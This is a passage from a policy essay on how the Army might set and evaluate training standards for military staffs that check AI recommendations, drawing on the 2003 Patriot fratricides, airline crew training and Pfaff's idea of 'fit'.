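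An outline on AI could produce a more elaborate version of the same thing. Officers would learn that a detail from the drone feed earns a GO, and they would write "seen, facing north" without checking the feed. Units would learn which kinds of errors the control team tends to plant and practice catching those. A spokesperson could then announce that every brigade staff had passed its evaluation in human judgment. This would sound more convincing than a policy phrase, so lawmakers and journalists might stop asking how staffs make decisions. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Georgia, raised a similar worry about a provision in the Senate's defense bill, telling Small Wars Journal that without further accountability it might preserve "the appearance of human control" while the substance erodes.

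Patriot's record also shows what a standard can achieve. Crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and they engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The hardware deserves much of the credit, and nobody compared these crews with untrained ones, but the crews did perform well on the task the Army had drilled and poorly on the one it had neglected.

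Airlines offer evidence on skills closer to judgment. Since about 1980, they have used a program called crew resource management to teach pilots to share information, question one another and speak up to a captain. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of this training in 2001 and found that it generally improved learning and changed crews' behavior, but they could not establish that it made flying safer. Accidents are rare and have many causes, so it is much harder to show that training prevents them than to show that it changes behavior. Commanders will likely have the same difficulty showing that training prevents wrong strikes.

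The best protection against training to the test is to make the test hard to predict. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, add that replaying the anomalies of 2003 isn't enough, because the next war will bring different ones. For a staff using AI, the control team could include at least one kind of error the unit has never drilled on, and evaluators could report separately how often the staff catches it. A staff that catches nine out of ten familiar errors but only one out of five unfamiliar ones has mostly learned to recognize the errors it practiced on.

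The Army could also make a rating less useful for deflecting criticism by publishing the detailed results along with it. A skeptic can question "caught 14 of 20 wrong recommendations, with version 4.2, at six minutes each" more easily than "trained." Some of these details might have to stay classified because they could help an enemy, but congressional committees can read classified reports.

Dropping the standard would not make oversight any less of a formality. A staff can approve recommendations without reading them whether or not it is evaluated, but without an evaluation nobody outside the staff would have evidence that this was happening.

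### Pfaff's case for fit

Pfaff raises a different problem, which would remain even if every staff took its evaluation seriously. He argues that the software's past reliability is not enough, because nobody can check a plan or forecast in advance. He wants soldiers to ask whether the people, tools and data together fit the situation well enough to help them understand it and adapt. Commanders and staffs would judge that fit in every decision cycle and watch for signs that their understanding of events was growing less accurate.

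On this view, a rating earned in March is a weak reason to trust a staff in November, even if the model and the officers are the same. The enemy may have moved into towns, changed its radios or learned what the software looks for. A plan may also work because of a chance correlation, so its success does not prove good fit.

A standard can account for changes in fit because only its wording has to be fixed. The proponent can require staffs to reassess the fit, and the control team can change the situation halfway through the exercise. The table lists Pfaff's three kinds of fit, with illustrative measures.

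| Kind of fit | What it concerns | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Whether the system detects what matters and presents it clearly, without overloading people | After the enemy starts hiding launchers under nets, the staff tells the commander within two hours that the tool is missing them |
| Inferential | Whether its explanations are plausible and suit the context | The staff writes down one rival explanation for the tool's main forecast, and looks for evidence that would separate the two |
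| Adaptive | Whether explanations lead to timely decisions, and feedback changes the picture | When new evidence contradicts the forecast, the staff revises it before the next planning meeting or records why not |

An evaluator can score all of these without knowing what the enemy commander intends. But a staff that promptly revised its forecast would still get a GO even if both the original and the revised forecasts were wrong.

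Pfaff's monograph also shows a flaw in the draft outline's rule that nobody may adjust the model. It describes soldiers whose software flags an odd formation of armored vehicles. They suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable nearby, such as air defenses. To find out which, they adjust the model to search for radio signals and supply trucks that would fit either explanation. A trainer should want to see this kind of active questioning, but the draft's rule could forbid it. The rule should ban retraining or replacing the model during the exercise but let officers change what they ask it to look for, with a log of each change.

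Pfaff presents fit as a complement to measures of reliability, so a proponent can use both fit and the catch rate. The catch rate is firmer because the control team has an answer key. Pfaff built his framework from theories of adaptation and cognition, so a proponent would need to test whether staffs that do well on measures of fit also make better decisions.

### Who takes the blame

A training standard can also make it easier to blame the operator. If a certified officer accepts a wrong recommendation, her superiors can point out that she passed a test on that skill. The people who chose the software, failed to update the database or set the pace of the strikes might then face fewer questions.

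Something like this happened with Patriot before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Hawley found that officials often dismissed human performance problems as isolated training issues that units could fix later, and that most never got fixed. Officials assumed that operators would make up for the software's known errors, though no test had confirmed that they could, and treating those errors as a training problem let developers leave them uncorrected.

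Central Command disciplined nobody over the Tornado shootdown, but after the F/A-18 loss, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted and called it an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do.

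The tactical director's case is also the best argument for having a standard. The board judged him on whether he recognized a false track and stopped a missile in flight, but the Army had trained its crews to emphasize speed and trust. A commander using AI without a published standard is in the same position. After a bad strike, investigators will decide how much checking was enough, with plenty of time and full knowledge of what the strike hit. A standard written beforehand would at least tell the commander what investigators expect.

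A passing grade can fairly be held against an operator only if the standard binds the institution too. The conditions in the outline describe what the Army must provide: a tool with a known error rate, an independent source, a legal adviser within reach and a certain amount of time. After a wrong strike, investigators should first compare those conditions with the real ones. Suppose a staff earned its rating on 100 recommendations in ten hours, or six minutes each, but received 400 in ten hours on the night of the strike. It then had ninety seconds for each, so its rating is poor evidence that the officer should have caught the error. Investigators would first ask who sent the staff four times the work it had trained for.

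If developers leave a known fault in the software on the grounds that trained users will catch it, they should likewise have to show that ordinary users with ordinary training do catch it. If those users miss the fault, it stays on the developers' list of things to fix.

A rating would not remove a commander's legal duties or excuse an unlawful strike.

### Faults that training cannot repair

The British inquiry listed several causes of the Tornado's loss that training Patriot crews could not have fixed. Each has a plausible equivalent for a staff using AI.

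| Fault in 2003 | Who could have fixed it | Equivalent for a staff using AI |
|---|---|---|
| The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, so they were very broad | Those who programmed the criteria | A tool tuned to the wrong enemy |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Logistics planners | No connection to an independent source |
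| The battery had not received one set of identification codes | Headquarters | Missing entries on the no-strike list |
| The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew | The aircraft's designers | A data feed that fails without an alert |
| The aircraft's published route did not take account of the Patriot batteries | Airspace planners | A schedule that leaves no time to check |

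Training might have helped if it had led the crew to hold its fire. The British inquiry concluded that the software would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley gives less than ten seconds. A crew can pause or call the next battery in a minute, but in ten seconds it can do little except trust the display. The British estimate is probably the better one for this incident, since the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements. Even with a minute, waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

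Attention also has limits. The general who asked for Hawley's review wanted to know how crews could stay alert through almost 24 hours of boredom and then handle one minute of panic. Hawley answered that people can't reliably do this and that expecting it is unrealistic. A commander can change the work rather than the officer, by shortening shifts, rotating officers between monitoring and other work, or having the tool present fewer and more important decisions.

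A demanding standard can help to locate faults in the tool or the pace of work. Army evaluators concluded that the Patriot software tested in 2006 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided. If capable staffs keep failing the same measure after good training, the tool or the pace is probably wrong for people. Until someone fixes the problem, the commander can limit the tool to fewer kinds of decisions.
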